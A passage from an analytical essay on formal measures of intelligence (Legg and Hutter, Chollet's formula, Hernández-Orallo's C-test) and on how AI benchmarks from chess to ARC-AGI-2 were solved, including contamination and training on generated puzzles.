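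A gigantic table of precomputed actions could therefore score as well as an elegant learner. Legg and Hutter considered Block's objection and accepted this result. In their view, a machine that succeeds in so many environments has an amazing ability to solve problems, however it works inside. This is the purest form of the capability view, and the sum in their measure includes every environment.

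A test based on the formula can only sample the environments, and anyone who knows how the examiner chooses them can prepare. Legg and Hutter saw part of this problem. They note that if the examiner approximated the sum by working through the environments from the simplest upward, the examiner would have to reset the agent each time so that it could not "cheat" by learning the order. But a reset would not stop a developer who knows the order from preparing the agent in advance. A fair test would therefore need some conditions on method, even though the definition sets none.

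The weights have also drawn criticism. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10, and Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring decisions across many environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little among simple languages, at least for highly intelligent machines, but *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Joel Veness later worked on a version that a computer could run, and their paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011),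 concedes that the original is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### Separating the learner from what it learns

Chollet uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. He writes H(*s*) for the complexity of *s*, and H(*s* | *t*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *s* given *t* as input. If *t* is a cookbook and *s* is the same cookbook with one recipe changed, H(*s*) is large but H(*s* | *t*) is small, because the program only has to describe the change.

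He then divides what people usually call an AI system into the intelligent system, which learns, and the skill program it produces for a particular task. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play video games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program.

During training, the task presents a situation and the current skill program responds. The task returns a score and some feedback, which the intelligent system uses to update itself and write a new skill program. When training ends, the last skill program is tested on new situations without the system that wrote it. Skill is the program's average result on those situations. This formalizes his distinction between process and product, and a benchmark score for a fixed program measures only skill.

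### Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet's formula contains three quantities besides skill and value. All three are measured against Sol, the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test. Suppose Sol is 1,000 bits long.

Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of Sol that is still missing when one already has the system as it was before training, IS₀, and the simplest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations, TrainSol:

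GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol).

If 700 of the 1,000 bits are missing, GD is 0.7. If the simplest program that fits the practice also passes the test, GD is 0.

The simplest program that fits past examples can fail on new ones, because it may leave out information that is only needed later. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

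Priors, P, are the share of Sol that the system already contains before it starts:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol).

Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess program that also contains a cookbook has almost the same priors for chess as one without it.

Experience, E, is a total over all the steps of training. At each step *t*, Chollet takes the number of missing bits that the new data could supply to the system in its current state, IS*ₜ*, then adds up the steps and divides by the length of Sol:

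E = Σ [H(Sol | IS*ₜ*) − H(Sol | IS*ₜ*, data*ₜ*)] / H(Sol).

Data count as experience only if they contain relevant information that is new to the system. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten lessons, repeating them ninety more times does not increase its experience. A slow learner that needs all hundred lessons gains experience from each one.

For a single course of practice, a task then contributes

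value × skill × GD / (P + E)

to the system's intelligence. Value is a number that says how much success at this task matters. If practice can go in several ways, the formula weights each successful course by its probability, so a system that learns the task only half the time loses half the contribution. The final measure is the average over all the tasks in a chosen scope.

### Three systems with the same skill

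In an invented example of the formula, three systems learn the same task, which has a value of 1, and each reaches a skill of 0.9 after one course of practice.

| System | P | E | GD | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.70 / 1.00 = 0.63 |
| Hand-coded program | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.018 |
| Data-hungry learner | 0.05 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 / 5.00 = 0.009 |

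The fast learner started with little relevant knowledge, and any simple rule that fits its practice examples would fail much of the test. The programmers of the hand-coded system supplied nearly the whole solution, so little remained to learn. The data-hungry learner started with even less knowledge than the fast one, but it practised on so many examples that the simplest program that fits them almost passes the test, as with the densely filled table of video-game screens. All three would tie on a leaderboard, although the fast learner's contribution is 35 times that of the hand-coded system and 70 times that of the data-hungry learner.

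Unlike P and GD, which are shares of the solution, E can exceed 1 because it is a running total. Suppose a lesson contains 100 relevant bits and the learner forgets all of them each time. Whenever the lesson is repeated, those 100 bits count as experience again. After fifty such lessons, the learner has received 5,000 bits about a 1,000-bit solution, so E is 5. The data-hungry learner in the table received 4,950 bits to fill a gap of 950.

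There is also a lower limit on P + E, which Chollet does not state but which follows from his definitions. Let R be the number of bits of the solution that are still missing, given everything the system contains at some moment. Before practice, R is (1 − P) × H(Sol). At each step, the system computes its new state from its old state and the new data. If it follows a fixed rule, without random choices, the new state cannot contain any information about the solution that was not already in the old state or the data. So R cannot fall by more than the experience of that step, ignoring a small overhead for describing the update. If the system finally produces the shortest solution, R has fallen to about zero, and the lessons must have supplied at least (1 − P) × H(Sol) bits. Dividing by H(Sol) gives E ≥ 1 − P, or

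P + E ≥ 1.

A system that makes random choices can get below this limit by a lucky guess. A system that finds a longer solution can also get below it, because a working program does not always reveal the shortest one.

Given this limit, dividing by P + E does not penalise built-in knowledge, because a programmer who moves 500 bits from the lessons into the code lowers E by as much as she raises P. The sum is exactly 1 for both the fast learner and the hand-coded program. They differ in GD, which cannot exceed about 1 − P because a system cannot be missing what it already contains. With priors of 0.95, the hand-coded program could have a GD of at most about 0.05.

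Repeated experience then separates learners that waste data from those that do not. If the data-hungry learner had wasted no data, its contribution would have been 0.045 instead of 0.009. That is still far below the fast learner's 0.63, so in this example the data-hungry learner's low GD reduces its contribution more than its wasted data does.

For any learner that obeys the limit, a skill of 0.9 on a task of value 1 is compatible with any contribution from 0 to about 0.9. The skill score gives only an upper bound on the task's contribution, and narrowing the range requires knowing GD, P and E.

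### Whether anyone could calculate it

No program can calculate H for every string. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even approximate H to within a fixed error for every string. A researcher who finds a short program for a string knows that H is no higher than the program's length, but generally cannot rule out a shorter program. This makes the ratios in Chollet's formula hard to trust, because an overestimate in the numerator raises GD and an overestimate in the denominator lowers it.

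Gurevich, a logician, also objects to the claim that the choice of programming language hardly matters. Changing the language changes H by at most a constant, but the constant can be large, and GD is a ratio. In his example, 1 bit is missing from a solution of 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In another language, every program might be a million bits longer, and GD would be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. Nobody would choose such a language, but a much smaller overhead can still change GD a lot. If 10 bits are missing out of 500, GD is 0.02, and adding 100 bits to both figures raises it to 0.18. The problem is worst for small puzzles with short solutions. Gurevich accepts that one could fix a language with little built in. He thinks the mathematics serves Chollet better as inspiration than as a foundation, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

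In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, their distribution and a budget of resources. He proves the more general result that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely, so any procedure must sometimes pass a system that is not AGI or fail to recognise one that is. The theorem rules out a perfect test for all possible systems, but not a test that is nearly always right about the systems people actually build. Shieber's judge, who relies on a random sample of conversation, was meant to provide only the second kind of test.

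### Choices that change the ranking

Even if all the quantities were known, somebody would have to decide which tasks count and how much. Suppose one system contributes 0.6 on visual puzzles and 0.1 on language tasks, while another contributes 0.2 and 0.4. With equal values, the averages are 0.35 and 0.30, so the first system ranks as more intelligent. If the language contributions are doubled before averaging, the averages become 0.40 and 0.50, and the second system ranks higher.

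Chollet openly holds that intelligence always relates to some scope of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only scope anyone can sensibly assess at present. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to put all agents on one absolute scale. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, keep his emphasis on how quickly and efficiently a system acquires skills but drop the human reference point, because human abilities are themselves specialised. They would instead look at important tasks inside and outside the human domain, though someone must still decide which ones are important. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the opposite concern, that a measure built around one class of abstract puzzle will show only how good a system is at those puzzles.

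The examiner must also choose the required level of skill. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines one student who learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but learns the last 10% faster. He asks which is more intelligent, and thinks that defining intelligence as learning efficiency wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula makes no such assumption, because it measures how much experience each learner needs to reach a fixed threshold. But the first student may rank higher at a threshold of 80% and the second at 99%, so the ranking depends on the threshold the examiner chooses.

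Legg and Hutter treat continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 as a small model of intelligent behaviour. In Chollet's formula it contributes nothing, however few numbers the system needed, because the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test, so GD is 0. The same applies to any puzzle whose intended rule is the simplest one that fits its examples. Chollet defends the general idea with the example of a ten-year-old who has learned only what would have got her the most sweets so far, and who is badly prepared for the rest of her life. This is a good reason to value knowledge that has not yet been useful, but a much weaker reason to give no credit for finding a simple rule from three examples, which most people would consider a fairly good sign of intelligence.

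### Priors that are hard to count

The formula needs a starting point, and it is not obvious where to put it for a large language model. Suppose one observer starts counting before the model has read any text and gets the data-hungry figures from the table, P = 0.05 and E = 4.95. Another starts with the finished model, which has kept 90% of the solution from its reading, so P is 0.90 and E may be only 0.10. The second calculation leaves out all the repetition, so P + E falls from 5 to 1. Even if GD stayed at 0.05, the contribution would be five times as large for the same model with the same skill.

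Nobody can list what a model has retained from an enormous collection of text, or measure how many bits of it bear on a given puzzle. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and says that a system with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. Read strictly, that rule would exclude large language models from a test that assumes only the knowledge people are born with.

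People also start with prior knowledge. Chollet draws on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. He argues that this innate knowledge must be modest, because evolution adds information to DNA very slowly, and only information that affected survival and stayed true for a long time. Humans share much of this knowledge with other animals.

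This argument about how much knowledge evolution left behind is reasonable, but it does not settle what the comparison should include. P includes the relevant information in a newborn but not the vast number of lives and deaths it took to select it. Counting only the result of evolution for a human, but every sentence in a model's training, including repeats, favours the human. It is fairer to start both at birth or both at the beginning of their histories, and these two comparisons could easily give different answers.

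Chollet also leaves innate learning strategies out of the priors an examiner should control for, because he considers them the intelligence he wants to measure. He admits that the boundary is subjective, since an inborn ability to navigate could count as either knowledge or a strategy. His formula does not draw this boundary, because it calculates P from the whole initial system, including the learning procedure. Any inborn assumption that shortens the solution therefore lowers the maximum possible GD, whether it is classed as knowledge or as a strategy.

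### What efficient learning leaves out

Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula ignores computation. Two systems that start with the same knowledge and learn from the same three examples get the same score, even if one tries ten candidate programs and the other a billion. Chollet mentioned efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but thought information was the most useful place to start. The omission has become more important since 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

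Some researchers doubt that learning belongs in the definition of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model that reliably solves a class of problems and then has its parameters fixed and all randomness removed. The model can no longer learn, but the paper still counts it as intelligent in that domain and treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension. In Chollet's terms, the fixed model is a skill program, so the two sides agree on what the model does but disagree on whether to call it intelligent.

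Joseph Chen makes a related point about children, who learn many things faster than adults. If intelligence were learning efficiency, he argues, people would become less intelligent as they grew up, which is not how anyone uses the word. Chollet can reply that he never claimed to have the one true definition, only a useful one for research. That still leaves open what his formula measures. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

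### Measures that someone can actually run

Several recent proposals try to avoid these problems. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) argues that earlier formal definitions do not provide a concrete family of tasks whose difficulty can be computed. It builds one by combining rules, and difficulty depends on how many and which rules the experimenter withholds during training. This lets the experimenter control a system's prior experience, but only in very small worlds, and the paper describes its hardest level as only a small step toward broad generalization.

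Other proposals measure intelligence by a system's outputs. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts correct answers that are independent of one another, relative to the system's capacity, so rewording an old answer adds little. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) measures how much probability a system gives to valid answers that would be rare under some baseline. Both need a standard of correctness, and the second also needs someone to choose the baseline, so both still depend on the examiner's judgement.

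Hernández-Orallo has the most developed alternative. He assigns each task a difficulty that does not depend on who has solved it, then measures a system's ability by how its success declines as difficulty rises. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, a set of letter series such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The next letter is g, because the series alternates between two sequences, a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. They based each item's difficulty on the length of the shortest program that generates it, with an allowance for running time. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, no other formal definition of intelligence had yet produced a usable test.

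The new version, C-test ONE, replaces the very simple computer of the original with a small language model. A "program" is now a hint in words, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The less probable the model finds the hint after reading the start of the series, the more bits it costs. The difficulty is

Kt = minimum of [cost of the hint + log₂(tokens the model needs to continue the series)],

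taken over all hints that lead the model to the right continuation. For example, a hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and if the model then needs 256 tokens, or word fragments, that adds 8 bits, for a difficulty of 18. In practice another model searches for good hints, so the figure is an upper estimate.

The software generated 151 series, and 51 passed all the checks, including a check that no comparably simple rule gives a different answer. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability, defined as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, had a correlation of 0.76 with an existing index of general capability over the ten models that appear in both. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, the fitted success rate fell to one third at a difficulty of 190 bits.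 The hardest items reached 380 bits.

These results bear on Gurevich's worry about the choice of language. When Hernández-Orallo used a different small model, Phi-4, to set the difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's one-third point moved only from 190 to 178 bits. But with a third, weaker model, that point was above the difficulty of the hardest item, so the scale depends on a good enough reference model. Three of the 51 series also had a simpler reading than the intended one. Removing the faulty items strengthened the correlation to −0.84.

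Hernández-Orallo also criticises ARC, Chollet's own benchmark, because the formula plays "no operative role" in it. People designed most of the items by hand and calibrated their difficulty against human performance. Hernández-Orallo's test calculates difficulty, and it handles prior knowledge by treating the common culture captured in a language model as a shared starting point. But it does not record what each system practised on. The generator is public, so a developer could presumably train a model on millions of similar series and raise its measured ability in bits. The result would not distinguish that model from one that had not trained on such series.

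## The record of solved benchmarks, from chess to ARC-AGI-2

Developers could train a system on millions of problems resembling Hernández-Orallo's letter series, as they have already done for other tests. AI researchers have been solving famous benchmarks since the 1990s and have left a fairly good record of how they did it. For each benchmark, one can ask what people expected a solution to require, how the winning system got its score, and what else that system could do. This evidence is observational, since nobody chose the cases at random or controlled the conditions, but some of it is hard to dispute.

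### Chess

In his 1973 essay *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Allen Newell complained that psychologists were piling up small experiments without getting closer to a theory of the whole mind. One of his remedies was to take a single complicated task, such as chess, and explain everything a person does in it. He listed what chess demands of people, from planning to learning from books. According to Chollet, many people in the 1970s thought chess required the entire scope of rational thought, so they assumed that a machine able to beat the champion would have it.

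IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second on hundreds of chips built for chess, and judged them by rules its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Grandmasters also prepared its openings, and they, rather than the machine, had done the learning from books that Newell had listed.

Deep Blue could not have played checkers unless its engineers rebuilt it. Chollet concludes that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, and that neither this knowledge nor the machine was useful for anything but similar board games. Newell's essay had also suggested a different goal, a single program that performs many different tasks. If the field had adopted that goal, nobody could have mistaken Deep Blue for a solution.

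### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map that neither side can see in full. Matches run in real time and often last 45 minutes, so a program cannot search through the possible continuations as Deep Blue did. Winning seemed to require teamwork and long-term planning.

OpenAI's Dota program, OpenAI Five, learned by playing against itself and had accumulated about 45,000 years of play by April 2019. A professional who played eight hours a day for twenty years would accumulate less than seven. That month, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. Teams could choose from only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, the characters that players control. Each game needs ten different heroes, so the restriction left fewer than one in four billion of the possible line-ups.

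A few days later OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. The program won more than 99% of these games, but Chollet reports that players well below championship level found strategies within days that beat it reliably. A team that had found a winning strategy could use it again, because OpenAI Five had finished learning before the public games and could not change its play as a human team would after losing twice to the same trick.

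This is more than anyone learned about Deep Blue, which IBM retired after the match. Thousands of strangers looking for weaknesses were a better test than two games against the best team in the world, even though nearly all the strangers lost.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a benchmark meant to escape this pattern, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task contains at least two example pairs of grids, and typically three. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and, within two attempts, produce the whole correct output for a new grid.

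In an invented example, each input shows several shapes on a black background, and each output contains only the largest shape, recoloured red. Most people would understand the rule after two pairs. Random guessing would almost never succeed, since even a three-by-three grid can be coloured in a billion ways.

The tasks need no language or facts about the world, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each follows its own rule, so a stored answer is useless, and three examples are far too few for ordinary statistical training. A high score was therefore expected to require learning something new on the spot. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's successor, still lists as a design aim that nobody should be able to prepare for any task in advance. Two people who tried the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

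### From 20% to 87.5%

The first public ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force program search. Its programmer wrote a library of grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an outline, and the computer tried combinations until one turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations there are 100 million sequences of four, too many for a person to try but not for a computer. Much of the relevant knowledge was in the library, which the programmer wrote after studying the public puzzles.

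This style of program dominated for three more years. Language models scored much lower, rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Ranking systems by ARC score in the summer of 2024 would have put a program that could only manipulate coloured squares far above a language model that could write essays, translate and debug code.

In 2024 the best competition score rose to 53.5% through test-time training. Before answering a task, the system makes extra versions of the examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains its network on them. Each task therefore gets a slightly different network. This is much closer to what Chollet had asked for than a fixed program is, though the network has already been trained on a great many ARC-style puzzles.

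In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 hidden tasks. With six samples per task, o3 scored 75.7% and stayed within the leaderboard's cost limit of $10,000. With 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. By ARC Prize's later price estimates, the two runs cost $2,680 and $456,000. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks at roughly $38,000 each, compared with about $5 to have a person solve one.

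ARC Prize called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said in the same post that o3 was not AGI. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed because those tasks exist to teach the format. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it affected the result.

The post also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then reach 81% on a hidden set, between o3's two scores. This result drew less notice but bears more directly on what o3's score proves, because special-purpose puzzle solvers had come within a few points of a model that also wrote software and proved theorems. The sets were not identical, so a difference of a few points means little.

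### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but combines more rules and steps in each task, and a typical task takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. Each task was solved by at least two ordinary people, though the average test-taker got 60% right.

OpenAI released o3 to the public that April and confirmed that it was not the same version as the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A lower score does not by itself show that o3 could never solve such puzzles, because the new ones are harder for people too. But an average person still solved more than half of them, so the size of o3's fall counts against it.

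The low scores soon rose. The table draws on that test, ARC Prize's (2025) review of the 2025 competition, and Faisal's (2026) report of this year's results, *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Main source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% or less | General reasoning model |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | Small model, generated puzzles, test-time training |
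| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | General reasoning model |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by the company Poetiq | 54% | General reasoning model, repeated checking and revision |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | Purpose-built system that runs offline |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the hidden tasks, and four teams passed it in the 2026 competition. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the winning score. The ARC Prize Foundation has retired ARC-AGI-2 from its official competitions and plans an ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027.

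*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one leading entry reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry starts from an open language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately, each writing small programs and testing them on the examples. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the system onto four modest graphics processors, Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. Frieder also trained the model further on records of its own attempts, and attributes the score to many such choices together rather than any single one.

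Much smaller systems have also done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and improves its answer in repeated passes, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no prior training. It starts afresh on each puzzle, looks for the most compact description of it, and scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and matched the Tiny Recursive Model on the public tasks.

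In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples and uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. The third-placed team in 2025 scored about the same on the hidden tasks with a heavily engineered neural network. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the combination scored 31.53%, so the two methods were evidently solving somewhat different puzzles, which the two scores alone gave no reason to suspect.

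None of these small systems can hold a conversation or book a train ticket. They may still be better learners, in Chollet's sense, than language models trained on most of the internet, and Vakde chose ARC to study learning from few examples. The benchmark's own rules don't exclude language models or methods that rely on masses of generated puzzles, so he tells readers to ignore both so that the score still reflects this kind of learning.

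### Preparing for tasks nobody has seen

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how developers can prepare a model even for hidden tasks. A developer asks the model to invent new tasks in the style of the public ones, has it solve them, and keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions and repeats the process with the improved model. This loop can produce millions of tasks.

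A hypothetical example shows why the number of training puzzles matters. Suppose every ARC puzzle combines three of 200 ideas, such as "find the largest object" or "continue the pattern", which allows 1,313,400 combinations. If a developer generates 10,000 training puzzles at random, fewer than 1% of the hidden puzzles will use a combination that appeared in training. With a million the figure is 53%, and with five million it is 98%, even though no hidden puzzle has leaked.

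In practice the match would be looser, because the Foundation's designers make their tasks by hand and can think of ideas outside the stock. The loop works well only if the public and hidden tasks closely resemble each other. They did in the first two versions of ARC, because the public tasks were meant to show people what to expect. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that designers must now make their hidden tasks different in kind from anything they publish.

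NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the NVARC team, presented the 2025 winner as a small model that outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It did outperform them at the time, but it had trained on large numbers of generated puzzles. The comparison was therefore between a model prepared specifically for ARC and larger models that could do many other things.

Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal some of this preparation. At its cheaper setting, the o3 preview scored 82.8% on 400 public tasks and 75.7% on the 100 hidden ones, though with only 100 hidden tasks a gap of that size could be chance. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports Poetiq's observation that many language models do significantly worse on the hidden sets, which suggests that they have memorised some public tasks. Training on look-alike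 tasks does not show up in this comparison, because it raises both scores.

### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The Foundation found a sign of such familiarity while testing Google's Gemini 3. The Foundation's software gives a model each puzzle as rows of digits, with no mention of ARC or of the fact that the digits stand for colours. Yet the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think included a "Green (3)" target and a "Magenta (6)" pattern, which match the colours in ARC's own display. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC material is well represented in the model's training data.

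The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model treated digits as colours and picked two different colours at random from the ten, it would have only a one in 90 chance of matching these two correctly. Gemini 3's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC, which let the model recognise it from the layout of the numbers.

The colour code is good evidence that models were exposed to ARC, but it doesn't show how many of their right answers came from that exposure. ARC has been public since 2019, and the internet is full of solvers, discussions and pictures that use the code, so a model could have picked it up without training on a single generated puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe that models have overfitted to both versions of ARC, meaning that the models have learned the test more than the ability behind it. But the researchers say they cannot tell whether developers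 intended this, and they cannot measure its effect on the scores.

### The case that the gains were real

The Foundation worries about overfitting, but it also reads the same history more favourably. Between 2019 and 2024, language models grew enormously and learned to do many things, but their ARC scores barely moved. The scores jumped when reasoning models appeared. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change, and that over the following year the same kind of model made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex widely useful.

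Models of this type later reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at that year's main university programming contest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that, by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. According to Faisal, when the ARC Prize team announced this year's results, it pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

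Someone who took o3's ARC score in December 2024 as a sign that language models were about to become much more useful would have been right, whatever share of the score came from familiarity with the puzzles. No similar advance followed Deep Blue's victory. The Decoder criticises laboratories for optimising until they reach a target score, but it also concludes that ARC pushed the field toward reasoning and adaptation.

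Chollet and colleagues offer an explanation that makes the simultaneous rise in scores less impressive. In their view, reasoning models work reliably when the underlying model already knows enough about the subject and a computer can check the answers. Programming, contest mathematics and ARC puzzles all meet both conditions. If so, the scores rose together because developers could apply one training method to all three, and the rise is weak evidence of ability on tasks without a clear right answer, such as settling a dispute between neighbours. They add that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way, which seems overstated, since most people reason much better about their own trade than about someone else's. And a method that works on almost any subject with checkable answers is already far more general than anything Deep Blue had.

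The favourable reading also requires knowing what kind of system got the score. When general-purpose models improved on ARC, their other abilities improved too. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than the released o3 at its low setting, without a similar improvement in other abilities. In the 2026 competition, the two leading teams on ARC-AGI-2 also took the first two places in the separate contest on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. But each contest had its own entries, so some of the ability that carried over belonged to the teams rather than to their systems.

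### What a history of famous tests leaves out

A single narrow system can refute the claim that a test result requires general intelligence. Deep Blue did this for championship chess, and AlexNot and the Tiny Recursive Model did it for certain ARC scores. These cases don't show how often systems without general intelligence pass a given test, and the strength of a score as evidence depends on that rate. On ARC-AGI-2, the rate is clearly high for a score of 10%, but for 91% there are only a handful of systems to judge by, most of them a few weeks old.

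Counting the famous cases would not help much, because there are very few of them and they are a poor sample of all solved benchmarks. Suppose 100 benchmarks have been solved, 70 by broadly capable systems and 30 by narrow ones. An embarrassing gap between expectation and result makes a good story, so people might still talk about 10 of the 30 but only 5 of the 70. Two thirds of the remembered cases would then involve a narrow system, although the true share is 30%. Companies have the opposite bias, and prefer to recall the benchmarks that came before a successful product.

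The record also contains little evidence of what the winning systems could do on other tasks. Deep Blue had no means of taking a reading test, so nobody gave it one. OpenAI Five played the public for a few days, but only in the same restricted version of Dota 2. Commercial models have scores on many other tests, but their developers may have prepared for those too.

Even within one benchmark, too much changes at once to isolate the cause of a higher score. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in the 2026 competition. Over that year, the open models that teams build on improved, and so did the software that lets a model write and test its own programs. Teams also learned from earlier winners' published solutions and had another year to generate practice puzzles. Any of these might account for most of the 67-point gain, and it is impossible to tell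 which from the two scores.

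## Experiments that keep the model and change the software around it

Running one model on the same tasks with different supporting software, called a harness, removes most of these rival explanations, because the model's training and knowledge stay the same. In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation both ran this kind of experiment with ARC-AGI-3. In the most extreme case, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with one harness and 98.0% with another.

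### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

In an invented example, a player presses a key and a blue square moves one cell. After a few more moves, she learns that the square cannot cross grey cells, that touching a yellow cell opens a gap in the wall, and that the level ends when the square reaches a ring. The next level adds a second square that mirrors the first. Real games have at least six levels. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the first level is deliberately easy and the later ones combine what the player has learned.

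The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that cultural knowledge would not help. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

There are 135 games, and anyone can play the 25 public ones. The Foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, and 55 private games for its competition. The paper describes the hidden games as harder than the public ones, with mostly different mechanics. But according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Either way, nobody can convert a score on the public games directly into a score on the hidden ones.

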